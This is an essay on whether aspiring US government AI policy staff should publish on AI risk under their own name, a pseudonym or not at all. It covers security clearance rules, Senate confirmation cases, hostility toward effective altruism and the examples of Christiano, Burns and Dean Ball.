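# Writing about AI risk before a government career: own name, pseudonym or silence

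## How government employers examine what a candidate has written

People who hope to work on AI policy in government often have to decide, before they apply for anything, whether to write publicly about the risks of AI. For example, a graduate might believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, want a job in a federal agency in Washington, and have a first essay ready to post. The graduate can publish it under their own name, publish it under a pseudonym (a lasting invented name that builds its own reputation), or keep quiet. Experienced people recommend each of these options. They disagree partly because they have different jobs in mind, and a Senate committee looks for different things than an agency's hiring manager does.

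Much of the argument is among people connected with effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find how to do the most good. Many of its members work on AI risk. Much of the debate about AI risk and this career question takes place on the EA Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites that anyone can read, and the graduate's essay might well appear on one of them.

### The kinds of job, and who does the screening

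Most federal employees are career civil servants, who are hired on merit and stay when the presidency changes hands. The whole federal workforce numbers about 2.1 million, according to *New Federal Rule Removes Civil Service Protections for High-Ranking Career Employees*, by the law firm Holtzman Vogel. A human resources specialist and a hiring manager normally read the applications, and either may search for a candidate's name. The law bars officials from discriminating over political affiliation, or over conduct that does not harm anyone's performance at work. *Policy Template*, from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, restates the full list of bans, which includes party affiliation but not opinions about policy. A manager who thought a post rash could argue that it bears on how the writer would do the job, and a rejected candidate would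 seldom learn the reason.

The White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 3 June 2026, weakened job protection for some senior career posts. Agencies still fill these posts on merit but can dismiss the holders without the usual procedures. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) puts the number of posts at about 8,000, 97% of them at GS-15 (the top grade of the ordinary pay scale) or the equivalent, and lists "subversion of Presidential directives" among the grounds for removal. A new graduate would start far below that grade. Someone a few years into a career could come under the new rules sooner at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, which has most of the reclassified GS-13 and GS-14 jobs according to FEDagent's *Federal Workforce Shift Begins as 8,000 Positions Move into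 Schedule Policy/Career*.

Unions and Democrats in Congress expect the government to use the new class of jobs for political firings. OPM replies that its rule forbids loyalty tests, and three lawsuits were under way in June (McKenzie, 2026, *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles*). OPM also tells agencies they may not appoint people to these posts for their affiliation or campaign work. Enforcement looks like the weak point, because under OPM's template an employee who thinks a manager broke the rules has 15 business days to complain to the agency's own lawyers and cannot take the complaint to the independent Office of Special Counsel.

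An administration chooses political appointees to carry out its programme, and they normally leave when it does. A president can make more than 4,000 such appointments, most without a Senate vote. At the end of January 2026, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *The Politicization of Federal Leadership*, 1,835 people held Schedule C posts (confidential and policy jobs, from junior assistants to chiefs of staff), and 770 held political posts in the Senior Executive Service, the top layer of management. The White House's Presidential Personnel Office selects them, with little or no independent vetting. Hires under Schedule G, a newer class of policy appointee, also need White House approval, according to FEDmanager's *Schedule G Hires Need White House Approval*.

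The Personnel Office may weigh a candidate's opinions openly, since these jobs are largely meant for people who agree with the president. Brookings' *Assessing President Trump's second-term staffing record* (2026) concludes that Trump's team put loyalty above all else. An attack on the president in a post would therefore probably hurt a candidate for these jobs more than anything in the post about AI. These jobs also turn over quickly. The Partnership for Public Service's *Quick exits* counts 934 Schedule C and political Senior Executive Service appointees who left in the first 18 months of Trump's second term, more than twice the number under either Obama or Biden.

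Roughly 1,300 further posts need the Senate's consent. *Federal Workforce Data* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found at least 130 such positions missing from the government's official online list. Nominees go through White House vetting, an FBI background check and usually a committee hearing, and a senator may vote against them for any reason.

Members of Congress hire their own aides, and a House member can have up to 18 permanent staff. The law that extends employment protections to Congress expressly lets an office consider an applicant's party and "political compatibility". The person reading an applicant's old posts is likely to be a chief of staff, who will mainly worry that one could embarrass the member.

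Fellows work in an agency or congressional office for a year or two, sponsored by an outside organisation such as the American Association for the Advancement of Science or the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places people who work on emerging technology. The sponsor's selection panel may count published writing on AI in a candidate's favour, while the host office also screens candidates by its own standards, which in Congress can be openly political.

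### What a clearance investigation covers

Many AI policy jobs in defence, intelligence and foreign affairs also require a security clearance, which is official permission to see classified information. An agency or contractor has to sponsor the candidate, who then fills in Standard Form 86, a questionnaire that runs to 136 pages in print. For *Social Media on the SF-86*, a July 2026 guide on the job site ClearedJobs.Net, Jones searched the form and found no question that asks for a username or profile. The form's three questions about conduct on computer systems concern unauthorised access and similar misuse over the past seven years.

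The candidate also signs a release that lets investigators obtain "publicly available social media information". The release stays in force as long as the person needs a clearance.

Investigators then check records, interview the candidate and talk to people who know them. Whether they also read the candidate's posts depends on the agency. The governing rule is the Security Executive Agent's *Collection, Use, and Retention of Publicly Available Social Media Information* (2016), known as SEAD 5, under which agencies "may choose to" collect public posts. The intelligence director's office (ODNI) announced the policy in *DNI Clapper Signs New Policy on Social Media for Federal Background Investigations* (2016), which confirmed that agencies don't have to collect them. SEAD 5's definition of social media includes any site where users create and exchange content, so it covers the EA Forum and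 LessWrong as well as X and Facebook.

SEAD 5 also sets limits:

- Investigators may not ask for passwords or have the candidate log in to a private account.
- They may not send a friend request, or use a third party to get round privacy settings.
- They may collect only posts that bear on the official guidelines for clearances.
- They must make "reasonably exhaustive efforts" to check that a damaging post really is the candidate's, and no agency may refuse a clearance solely on unverified material.

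An adjudicator then weighs the file against the thirteen guidelines in the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), or SEAD 4. The adjudicator must consider the whole person, including how serious and recent the conduct was and how old the person was at the time, and must resolve any doubt in favour of national security. A rejected candidate can ask for a review.

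Six of the thirteen could plausibly apply to posts by someone working on AI. The examples in the right-hand column are hypothetical.

| Guideline | What it lists as a concern | A post that might raise it |
|---|---|---|
| A. Allegiance | Advocating sabotage, or sympathy with people who use force to influence the government | A defence of attacks on data centres as a way to force Washington to act |
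| B. Foreign influence | Foreign contacts that create a heightened risk of pressure or manipulation | An account of close work with a group that has ties to a foreign government |
| E. Personal conduct | Dishonesty, or a pattern of poor judgement | A story that contradicts an answer on the form; repeated abuse of other people |
| H. Drugs | Illegal drug use, or a stated intention to continue it | A write-up of recent experiments with psychedelics |
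| K. Protected information | Disclosing classified or proprietary material | Confidential details from a former employer's AI lab |
| L. Outside activities | Work for anyone who publishes on defence, foreign affairs or protected technology | A byline that reveals a continuing role at a think tank working on chip exports |

Guideline L comes closest to covering ordinary AI policy work. It concerns ties that conflict with a person's security duties, regardless of what the person's essay argues. Ending such a tie when told to can resolve the matter.

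None of the thirteen guidelines mentions a belief that AI may escape human control or a call to slow its development. Investigators may collect only posts that bear on the guidelines, so an essay expressing such views gives them nothing to use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Using Social Media in Background Investigations* (2016) drew much the same conclusion about public posts in general when the policy came out. Even ordinary political views seldom matter. ClearanceJobs (2015), a news site for people with clearances, says the allegiance guideline rarely causes a denial.

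An adjudicator who found all talk of human extinction absurd could still use two of the guidelines against a candidate. Guideline E covers adverse information that no other guideline covers, if it adds to a picture of questionable judgement. Guideline I, on psychological conditions, mentions "paranoid" and "bizarre" behaviour. A sober essay would be weak evidence under either guideline, though a long run of frantic posts would be somewhat stronger.

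### How often anyone looks

The rules are public, but how agencies apply them mostly is not. In Nextgov's *Social Media Monitoring in the Security Clearance Process*, from December 2022, the clearance lawyer Sean Bigley recalled "one time, one case" in which security officials had denied a clearance on their own initiative after monitoring social media. Otherwise, posts tended to surface because somebody reported them. This is one lawyer's four-year-old account, but it suggests that a hostile colleague was then more likely to cause trouble than a government search.

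For 2026, Jones could find no federal source that shows which agencies read applicants' posts, and no official figures on denials. People who already hold clearances are under continuous vetting, a system of automated checks. ClearanceJobs (2021) reported that the Defense Department's version drew on criminal, financial and similar records but not social media. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and Continuous Vetting* lists similar sources, again without social media. Yet a federal statute requires agencies to include social media in reviews of cleared staff at least twice every five years. Nobody outside the agencies seems to know how they carry this out.

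Examining a candidate's writing is also getting easier. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, quotes an official of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs many of the investigations, on using AI for "little tiny decisions" that then go to a human. This does not mean the agency's software reads forum posts. But a language model could read a decade of someone's comments in minutes, while an investigator would need days, so Bigley's remark is a poor guide to the scrutiny a person entering government now will face over a career.

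Officials can also bypass the process. In August 2025 the Director of National Intelligence revoked 37 clearances and announced it on X, accusing the holders of politicising intelligence. According to *Purged by Tweet* (The Steady State and Hannah, 2026), one of them, an intelligence officer for 41 years, had no social media accounts and received no interview and no specific allegation. This is one side's account, but if it is accurate, staying off social media did not protect the officer.

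### Confirmability: insults and policy views

In Washington, "confirmability" means how likely a person is to win Senate approval, though people also use it loosely to mean whether someone can be appointed at all. The standard cautionary example is Neera Tanden, the head of a left-leaning think tank, whom President Biden chose to run the Office of Management and Budget. She had spent years insulting politicians on Twitter, including Republican senators whose votes could have saved her nomination. She deleted more than a thousand tweets before the hearings and apologized to the senators, but the apology did not help. In a Senate split 50–50, the Democrat Joe Manchin opposed her over "overtly partisan statements", the moderate Republicans followed, and she withdrew in March 2021.

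Tanden's views on the budget were close to Biden's. The Senate later confirmed Shalanda Young, who also supported Biden's programme, to the same job. Young had been a senior congressional aide with good relations in both parties and no comparable history of insulting tweets. This suggests that Tanden's nomination failed because of the insults, though senators also raised the think tank's corporate donors. Tanden then took White House posts that need no Senate vote and ended up running domestic policy.

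Trump's 2025 nomination of Paul Ingrassia to lead the Office of Special Counsel ended the same way. Ingrassia's public posts and associations had already made some Republicans uneasy. In October, *Politico* published racist messages that it reported he had sent to a private group chat, including a reference to having "a Nazi streak". His lawyer questioned whether the messages were authentic. Several Republican senators declared their opposition, and Ingrassia withdrew the next day. Policy played almost no part. The messages that ended the nomination were private, so staying off public sites would not have removed the danger.

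Polite writing can also end a nomination. Sarah Bloom Raskin, Biden's choice in 2022 for the Federal Reserve's top post in bank supervision, had written politely, under her own name, that the Fed should not prop up fossil fuel companies. Manchin, whose state produces coal, cited her public statements and refused to vote for her, and the nomination collapsed. Her writing directly concerned the powers of the office, and the deciding senator had a strong opposing interest. An essay on AI risk could do similar damage to a nominee for a post that regulates AI companies. It is less likely to matter for a post elsewhere in government, and a graduate is many years away from being nominated for either.

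### Neutrality in the career service

The relevant standard for most civil servants is impartiality. US ethics rules require federal employees to act impartially and give no private organisation preferential treatment. The Hatch Act restricts their partisan activity, meaning activity aimed at the success or failure of a party, a candidate or a partisan group. An essay on AI risk is not partisan by this definition unless it tells people how to vote. These rules govern what employees do in office and don't require applicants to have no prior opinions.

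How neutral a candidate needs to appear depends on the job. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced models that private companies build. An applicant who had called one of those companies reckless would give it grounds to complain about the tests, but one who had written a general essay on AI risk would not. Writing can also raise doubts about whether a candidate would follow policy. OPM expects career staff to implement the administration's policies faithfully, and the White House complains that some refused to help during Trump's first term because they personally disagreed. A manager who reads that the administration's AI policy is a disaster may fairly ask whether the writer would carry it out, but a post about how AI systems fail gives no reason to ask.

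Britain sets out the duty of impartiality in more detail. The Civil Service Code requires officials to serve governments of different parties equally well, and to keep the confidence of current ministers while remaining able to work with future ones. The government's social media guidance applies the Code to both personal and official accounts, and senior officials may not comment publicly on matters of national political controversy. These rules bind people already in post, but officials have sometimes looked at what people wrote earlier. In 2023 they withdrew a conference invitation to Dan Kaszeta, a chemical weapons expert, because of tweets critical of the government, and later apologised.

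## The case for staying off the public record

Officials could hold Dan Kaszeta's tweets against him because the tweets were public. Some advisers on AI policy careers conclude that a newcomer should leave nothing to find. A stranger with a pile of applications sees a name and a few search results, and these advisers think an empty results page is safer than an odd one. But keeping quiet only limits what a search can find of a person's writing, and the search can also turn up where they worked and whom they gave money to.

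### Being hard to find

The argument goes back at least to spring 2022, when *Consider Changing Your Forum Username to Your Real Name* (Gruban, 2022) encouraged EA Forum users to switch to their full names. Another user soon replied suggesting the opposite. They agreed that real names suit anyone who wants the public to associate them with EA, but doubted that everyone should want this.

The reply sorted people by how easily a stranger could find their EA ties on Google. A "public EA" is someone whose ties turn up after about a minute of searching their full name, and a "private EA" is someone whose ties don't turn up even after an hour. Many people fall in between. A forum account under a real name makes someone public, and so does an entry on an EA organisation's staff page, even for a bookkeeper who has never published anything.

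The user was thinking mainly of people who want some power without much controversy, such as policymakers and senior researchers. They might be happy for the public to connect them with clean-water charities but not with billionaires and cryptocurrency. The user thought a Twitter pile-on was more likely than the press turning against the whole movement, but that bad press would do more harm. Something like that happened in November, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was effective altruism's "standard bearer" until his fraud conviction damaged the movement's reputation, according to Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. People who had put "effective altruist" in their profiles that spring were now publicly tied to a movement in scandal, whatever they had written.

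The user also called going public irreversible, and worried that the movement's habit of openness pushed newcomers to do it without thinking it over. Someone who stays private can come forward later. The user was mostly right about irreversibility. The forum's staff offered to hide a user's profile page from search engines, but warned that profile details also appear elsewhere on the site, and other websites copy the forum's posts. The damage can still fade with time. Clearance adjudicators, for example, must consider how long ago something happened.

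The most useful evidence came from a commenter who had kept their ties to effective altruism private. Powerful people who now backed the commenter's work would have hesitated to work with them had they known, because of bad experiences with other effective altruists. The commenter expected these colleagues to forgive the ties if they found out now, because they had known the commenter long enough, but finding out when they first met would have done real harm. Job applicants are in that early position, because the people reading their applications know almost nothing else about them.

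Others in the thread objected. One doubted that any sane employer would fire someone over their views on how to distribute charity funding, and thought that people who hide under pressure leave those who stay public more exposed. The private commenter answered that silence is different from lying, since everyone leaves most of their beliefs unsaid, and that someone who still posts anonymously isn't misleading allies about their numbers.

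The commenter's story is one anonymous person's guess about what other people would have done, and nobody can check it. But if the advice to keep quiet is right, most of the evidence for it would still be guesses like this, because a candidate who never hears back doesn't learn that a search result was the reason, and no newspaper covers it. The shortage of documented cases is therefore weak evidence against the advice. It also means people can go on giving the advice for years without finding out whether it works.

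### What the donations post claims

The most detailed attempt to quantify such career harms is mainly about donations. *Considerations around career costs of political donations* appeared on LessWrong in October 2025, and someone who said they had not written it shared it on the EA Forum. The author, "a technical person, not a policy person", spoke to about seven people who work in policy and showed some of them a draft. More than once, one reviewer thought the bar for an item was too high while another thought it was too low. The author took this to mean the bar was about right, but it could equally mean that nobody knows where it should be.

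The author wants more people to donate to politicians who support AI safety and worries that readers will be too cautious. This makes the costs they concede somewhat more believable, although the evidence for nearly all of them comes from private conversations.

According to one author, the Presidential Personnel Office looks at party affiliation, public statements and donations, but seems to care most about donations. It may miss statements that are hard to find. The author points out that administrations have to screen many people quickly, and that donations work well for this. US law makes contributions to candidates public, so a vetter can search for a name and get a list, while reading ten years of forum comments takes much longer, at least without AI.

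The author had heard that someone lost a fairly important political appointment because of a $25 donation to Hillary Clinton years earlier, and had heard "many other stories that rhyme with this". None of them involved the civil service, where screening by donation is illegal. The author guesses that giving more than $10,000 to Democrats currently makes it about 20% harder to become a civil servant, and that donations matter little for engineering jobs. *Consider not donating under $100 to political candidates*, another forum post from 2025, reports that several people in AI governance said gifts of under $10 had ruled candidates out of policy positions. All of these stories are anonymous.

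The author suspects that a known tie to EA or AI safety may now do more to keep someone out of government than their political party does. They think this was also true under Biden, and that it is hard to say whether it will stay true. This is the most important claim for someone with an unpublished essay, but the author gives it only two sentences, with no example or estimate. If it is right, a careful essay that never mentions a politician could still hurt its writer by linking them to AI safety, as could the writer's last job.

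### Working the checklist

The author advises people who are seriously considering a policy career, and would work for a Republican administration, not to donate at all, though some large donors may give to Republicans. The post ends its advice with a points quiz for technical people with other plans. It is meant to identify the few who would fit so well in a Republican administration that they should avoid donating to Democrats in case they are needed. The threshold is 11 points.

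These are the main deductions, sorted by cause:

| Cause | Item | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and speech | Statements someone could dig up that sound "woke" or anti-Trump | −0.5 |
| Writing and speech | Very easily found statements that are very "woke" or very anti-Trump | −1 |
| Writing or work | Obvious public affiliation with EA or AI safety | −1 |
| Work | A job at a strongly EA- or AI-safety-affiliated institution | −1 |
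| Work | That institution has a "doomer" image or little technical standing | −1 |
| Donations | Any adult donation to Democrats or a prominent anti-Trump Republican | −1 |
| Donations | A donation to Clinton, Biden or Harris | −2 |
| Donations | At least $1,000 to Democrats | −1 |
| Donations | A donation to Democrats in the last four years | −1 |

A hypothetical engineer who has never donated to anyone would score 13 points. She gets three because she would accept a pay cut to work in the Trump administration, and two because she could expect to get a security clearance. She gets one each for being a US citizen, being over 30, having some seniority, having spent two years at a big AI company, getting on with people of all politics, being reliable, producing good work steadily, and having a record of making things happen in confusing situations.

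She loses one point for now working at a nonprofit with strong EA ties, one for being publicly known as an AI safety researcher, and one for a scathing quote she once gave a newspaper about Trump, which comes up immediately in searches for her name. Her score is 10, below the threshold. It may even be 9.5, because the instructions are to subtract everything that applies, and the quote arguably also counts as a statement someone could dig up.

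A score of 10 means that she probably won't have a government career, so she can donate to Democrats without worrying much about harming one. It does not measure her chance of being hired. The author built the quiz to decide who should refrain from donating, called the exercise "kind of silly", and noted that some of the factors should really be multiplied together.

The relative sizes are still interesting as a summary of what a few people in policy believed in 2025. Without the newspaper quote, she would score 11 and pass. Removing her essays on AI might not improve her score, because her employer already marks her as an AI safety person. A $25 gift to Kamala Harris in 2024 would have lowered her score by four points, more than her job, her reputation and the quote combined. Writing can also raise the score, since policy credentials such as a well-regarded think tank report earn a point.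 On these numbers, someone who wants to keep open the option of working in a Republican administration should worry first about donations, then about attacks on the president, then about essays on AI.

### Two appointments at the AI testing centre

Two appointments at CAISI are a partial check on these arguments. In April 2024, when CAISI was still called the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department made Paul Christiano the institute's head of AI safety. Christiano had ignored nearly every warning in the case for silence. A year earlier, he had published his estimates on LessWrong under his own name, giving a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. The department appointed him even after press reports, based on unnamed sources, that some staff at the institute's parent agency were threatening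 to resign over his links to EA.

Christiano was also one of the best-known researchers in the field and had helped develop a standard method for training language models. A graduate with the same opinions and no such record could not count on the same treatment. His case does show that someone could publish alarming estimates and still get a senior technical post under Biden. The reported objections concerned his affiliation, though his posts had made it easy to see.

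The second appointment came in April 2026, when the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre. Ian Duncan of the *Washington Post* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the White House pushed him out after four days. MeriTalk, a government technology news site citing the *Post*, reported that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, also attributes his exit to the Anthropic ties and notes that nobody gave a detailed public explanation.

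*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), published in the conservative *Daily Signal*, gives a milder account. It reports that Burns was still going through onboarding when the department picked Chris Fall, an official from Trump's first term. A Commerce official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. The accounts differ on whether he had properly started, but none of them mentions anything he wrote. The department had chosen Burns even though he had discussed his alignment research on LessWrong under his own name.

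Burns's employer was the problem. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk, although the National Security Agency was reportedly using its newest model at the time. Silence would not have helped Burns, because Anthropic would still have been on his CV. The donations quiz, written six months earlier, awards a point for two years at a big AI lab, but experience at Anthropic was apparently disqualifying for this job that month.

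Fall resigned in July after three months. By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and its staff were reporting to the White House. Most jobs at the centre are not political appointments, but with the White House so involved, an applicant for a technical post might now face some of the same scrutiny.

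### The attacks of September 2026

The strongest recent evidence for avoiding the EA label came in mid-September 2026, after several leaders of AI companies called for slower development. Trump called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax". The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, complained of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of groups linked to EA, as Scribner reported. Hegseth accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric" (Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*).

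A week later, a memo against EA was circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), who obtained a copy, report in *Scoop* that it was written by a Trump political adviser who works outside the White House. The adviser described EA as a fringe, cultish movement that "built the AI-doom pipeline", and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei, among the people behind it. Both have publicly denied being effective altruists. The adviser relied on their connections, including Daniela Amodei's marriage to a man who once ran a philanthropy that worked on AI safety.

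Like a public denial, a blank record may not stop people from linking someone to effective altruism. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, from November 2025, shows how indirect such links can be. Two leaders of the nonprofit, the Horizon Institute, had worked at a Georgetown think tank whose founder, Jason Matheny, has a reputation as a "luminary" among effective altruists. A Horizon fellow who had never posted anything could still appear in a similar article because of who paid for the fellowship.

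None of these reports describes an agency turning someone down because of the memo or the speeches. But they do show that senior officials dislike the movement, and at least some of the people who hire for those officials probably take that into account. Some of the hostility is also bipartisan. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy", which fits the donations author's view that the label was already a burden under Biden. Someone who wants a policy job and has no particular need to call themselves an effective altruist has a good reason not to, though they can still write about AI.

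### A change of tone, and what it does to forecasts

Trump's own language then softened. On 4 October he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence. In early November Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen that month, he said the two had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed. But according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders on 19 November that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

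The people around him also changed. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, had run the White House's AI policy for eight months, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*, but Stephen Miller has since replaced her. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, left in November. Some sources called his departure amicable, but a White House official said Miller had pushed him out because he "lacked the strong cyber credentials" (Hanson, 2026, *Trump replaces cyber chief after week of Tech Chaos*). If the official is right, loyalty was not enough for Cairncross to keep his job.

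This is a fair argument for silence. If nobody can tell which opinions will be a liability in two years, the safest course is to have none on the public record. The argument is persuasive for attacks on politicians, which gain a newcomer little and can still hurt years later, but less so for writing about AI risk. In mid-September, a graduate might have shelved an essay calling for limits on advanced AI because the president had just called the danger a hoax. Less than two months later, the president said he didn't mind guardrails. The public was already worried, too. A *Politico* poll that Forlini cites found that 63% of Americans think AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

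The effect of the EA label is harder to forecast. A president who accepts guardrails can still dislike effective altruists, and the next vetting officer can still read the September attacks online. Democrats won control of the Senate in November, and from January every Trump nominee will need some of their votes, as Hanson notes. An old quote attacking Trump might then not hurt a nominee with those senators, though the White House would still have to pick that person first. A graduate applying for a first job now will probably work under several presidents, and the donations author would not guess what a Vance administration would want in 2029.

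## The case for writing under one's own name

A graduate who keeps quiet to avoid these risks also gives up any career benefit the essay might have brought. People who recommend writing under one's own name think this loss usually outweighs the risks, especially for a newcomer no employer has heard of.

### What a name adds to an essay

In 2022, an EA Forum user encouraged others to switch to their full names, giving mostly social reasons. People who had read someone's comments could recognise the name on a conference badge and start a conversation. The user had been keeping a mental list of which real names, forum names and Twitter handles belonged to the same person. Regulars often knew who was behind a pseudonym, but newcomers didn't.

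A recruiter for EA organisations said they liked to look for talented people among the forum's writers, and that a full name made it easier to get in touch. When another user asked whether they also searched the forum for signs that someone was unfit, the recruiter answered "no". When a colleague asked how recruiting from the forum worked, the recruiter said they mainly invited people to apply, and conceded that they could invite anonymous writers too. Someone else asked why applicants couldn't link to their forum profile, as programmers link to their code.

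A real name helps when an employer comes across a good essay by a stranger and wants to know who wrote it. If the graduate has already applied, the employer can judge the writing from a link, whatever name is on it. Few federal hiring managers are likely to browse the EA Forum for talent, though, so a graduate who wants to be discovered this way probably has to publish where policy people read.

Jordan Schneider, who runs the ChinaTalk newsletter and podcast, makes the strongest claims for writing under one's own name. In *Policy*, ChinaTalk's July 2025 career guide, he calls writing online the surest way to get a first policy job. He argues that good grades alone won't get anyone hired, because more people want these jobs than there are openings. Employers want to know how an applicant thinks and writes, and a single-author essay shows them. Writing regularly is also practice for the job.

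Schneider thinks a reputation built through public writing lasts longer than one built inside an organisation. He estimates that perhaps five people will know about a consultant's good work, while everyone who might later hire the consultant can read a good essay. He quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who says that internal work gets a person promoted but a reputation outside the company means there is always another job. An outside reputation matters in Washington because appointees and congressional aides can lose their jobs after an election.

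Writing can also influence policy before the writer has any job. Schneider estimates that a month of weekly posts on a narrow subject will bring in about 100 subscribers from the field, roughly the attendance at a think tank's launch event. He says the staffers who draft laws are mostly in their twenties and early thirties and like reading things that are both engaging and useful for their work. He credits an essay by the chip analyst Dylan Patel with helping to pass the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American semiconductor factories. That claim is hard to check because so many people were pushing for the law.

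Beginners are unlikely to see this at first. Even ChinaTalk, with 50,000 free subscribers, gets fewer than a dozen substantive responses to a post. Schneider offers this to reassure nervous writers, but it addresses only part of the risk. Contacts and influence depend on readers, but a vetting officer can find an unread essay by searching for the writer's name. Someone who publishes two provocative essays and then stops may therefore take on much of the risk for almost none of the benefit.

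### How Dean Ball got a White House job

The usual success story is Dean Ball, who worked for about ten years at policy think tanks, mostly in management. In January 2024 he took an immediate pay cut to start Hyperdimensional, a newsletter about AI. By April 2025 he had published 75 essays and had more than 7,500 readers, according to his farewell post there.

Ball first drew wide attention as a critic of SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, an August 2025 interview, the host Nathan Labenz says that this early criticism interested other opponents and led to several rounds of revisions. Labenz was also impressed that Ball moderated his criticism as the bill changed. AI companies and academics were also lobbying for changes, so it is hard to say how much Ball contributed.

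Ball told Labenz that he never sought a job in the Trump administration. A week or two after the 2024 election, he published an essay on what the new government should do about AI, and he would have recommended much the same if Kamala Harris had won. People he knew who were about to join the administration got in touch. He eventually met Michael Kratsios, Trump's choice to run the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), who asked if he would like to join the government. Arranging the job took months. Congress gives OSTP a small budget, and many of its staff formally belong to other agencies, universities or nonprofits.

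His earlier work also seems to have helped him once he was in government. Ball led the drafting of the AI Action Plan, the administration's national strategy for AI. He later wrote on Hyperdimensional that the first draft took him about two weeks and that the final version was not very different. He advises people to have their ideas "pretty well baked" before they enter a policy role, because the job leaves no time to develop them. People can develop ideas in private, but Ball thinks public criticism improves his. When he announced his departure after four months, in the Hyperdimensional essay *Know Thyself*, he wrote that he had missed the feedback and scrutiny.

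It is less clear that the essays got Ball the job. *Considerations around career costs of political donations* describes him as a prolific policy writer with a great network and a "very traditional conservative career" at the Manhattan Institute, the Hoover Institution and the Mercatus Center. It adds that this career did not keep open the option of working for a Democratic administration. When Ball was starting the job, Nihill reported in *OSTP taps policy scholar Dean Ball as AI, emerging tech advisor* that he had also run a foundation devoted to the Republican president Calvin Coolidge. Ball was new only to AI, though Labenz presents him as proof that a newcomer can reach the top in as little as a year. A graduate who published the same essay that November, but had no friends about to join the administration, might not have heard from anyone.

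Ball's record suited his employer well, though not on every point. On his blog, he had defended the AI Safety Institute and warned that the administration's dismissal of probationary employees could have destroyed it. He had also written about Republican efforts to expand presidential power. These posts did not keep him out of the administration, but he still had to satisfy the Presidential Personnel Office, whose questions he describes in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*. The office wanted to know that candidates were loyal and that they could predict the president's position on an issue they had never discussed with him. Candidates who have published detailed views on AI law may find it easier to show that they can make such predictions, as long as their views are close enough to the president's.

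Ball is a weak precedent for someone whose essays call for strict limits on AI, because he was best known for opposing a safety bill. Paul Christiano's appointment under Biden is a closer precedent, though few applicants have his technical record.

Ball kept writing after he left, and OpenAI hired him in June 2026 to lead a new team, Strategic Futures. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) describes him as a vocal critic of both the AI industry and the government. A month later he predicted on X that the administration would end up creating regulatory risk for companies that use Chinese models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary, called him the "supreme village idiot" of AI, and Ball had to explain that he was not recommending the policy he had predicted. Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) suggests that the quarrel could bring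 OpenAI more government scrutiny. A post he wrote on his own account might therefore hurt his employer, and a chief of staff in Congress worries about the same risk when reading an applicant's old posts.

### What career guides recommend

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives advice on high-impact careers, also favours writing. Its guide *AI policy in the US government* advises that people who need more experience build a reputation for knowing about policy, and the first method it lists is writing online about AI policy questions. It also recommends junior jobs at think tanks, partly because they offer a chance to publish. The guide does not discuss pseudonyms.

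The guide's main warning is about party ties. Many of these jobs are partisan, and 80,000 Hours says that past ties to one party, including donations, effectively lock a person into that party for many roles. They may also rule out political appointments while the other party holds the White House. The guide lists politicising AI safety among the ways a well-meaning person can do harm, because opponents can dismiss the subject more easily once it is associated with one ideological camp. A partisan essay about AI risk could therefore harm efforts to reduce that risk as well as the writer's career.

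Schneider tells readers to "highly discount" the possibility that someone will dig up their old posts and block their confirmation as an assistant secretary. He says he can "almost guarantee" it won't happen if they have no mean streak and don't attack people personally, and he gives Neera Tanden as an example of behaviour that is easy to avoid. He also points out that JD Vance wondered in 2016 whether Trump was America's Hitler and is now vice president. But Vance is a poor model for a job applicant, since he publicly recanted and then won a Senate race with Trump's endorsement. Schneider suggests that anyone who is still nervous start by writing anonymously.

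His guarantee is too strong. Sarah Bloom Raskin attacked nobody personally and still lost her nomination over what she had written. But he is probably right about most beginners, who will never face a Senate vote and whose more immediate problem is that no employer knows their work. He also gave this reassurance more than a year before the September 2026 attacks on effective altruism.

The guides are not fully independent of each other. They come from a small circle of people who have done well by being visible and who pass on each other's advice. 80,000 Hours sponsored Schneider's post, and the Horizon Institute, which runs the career site Emerging Technology Policy Careers, recommends his guide in Horizon Launchpad's *You're probably underestimating what you can contribute*.

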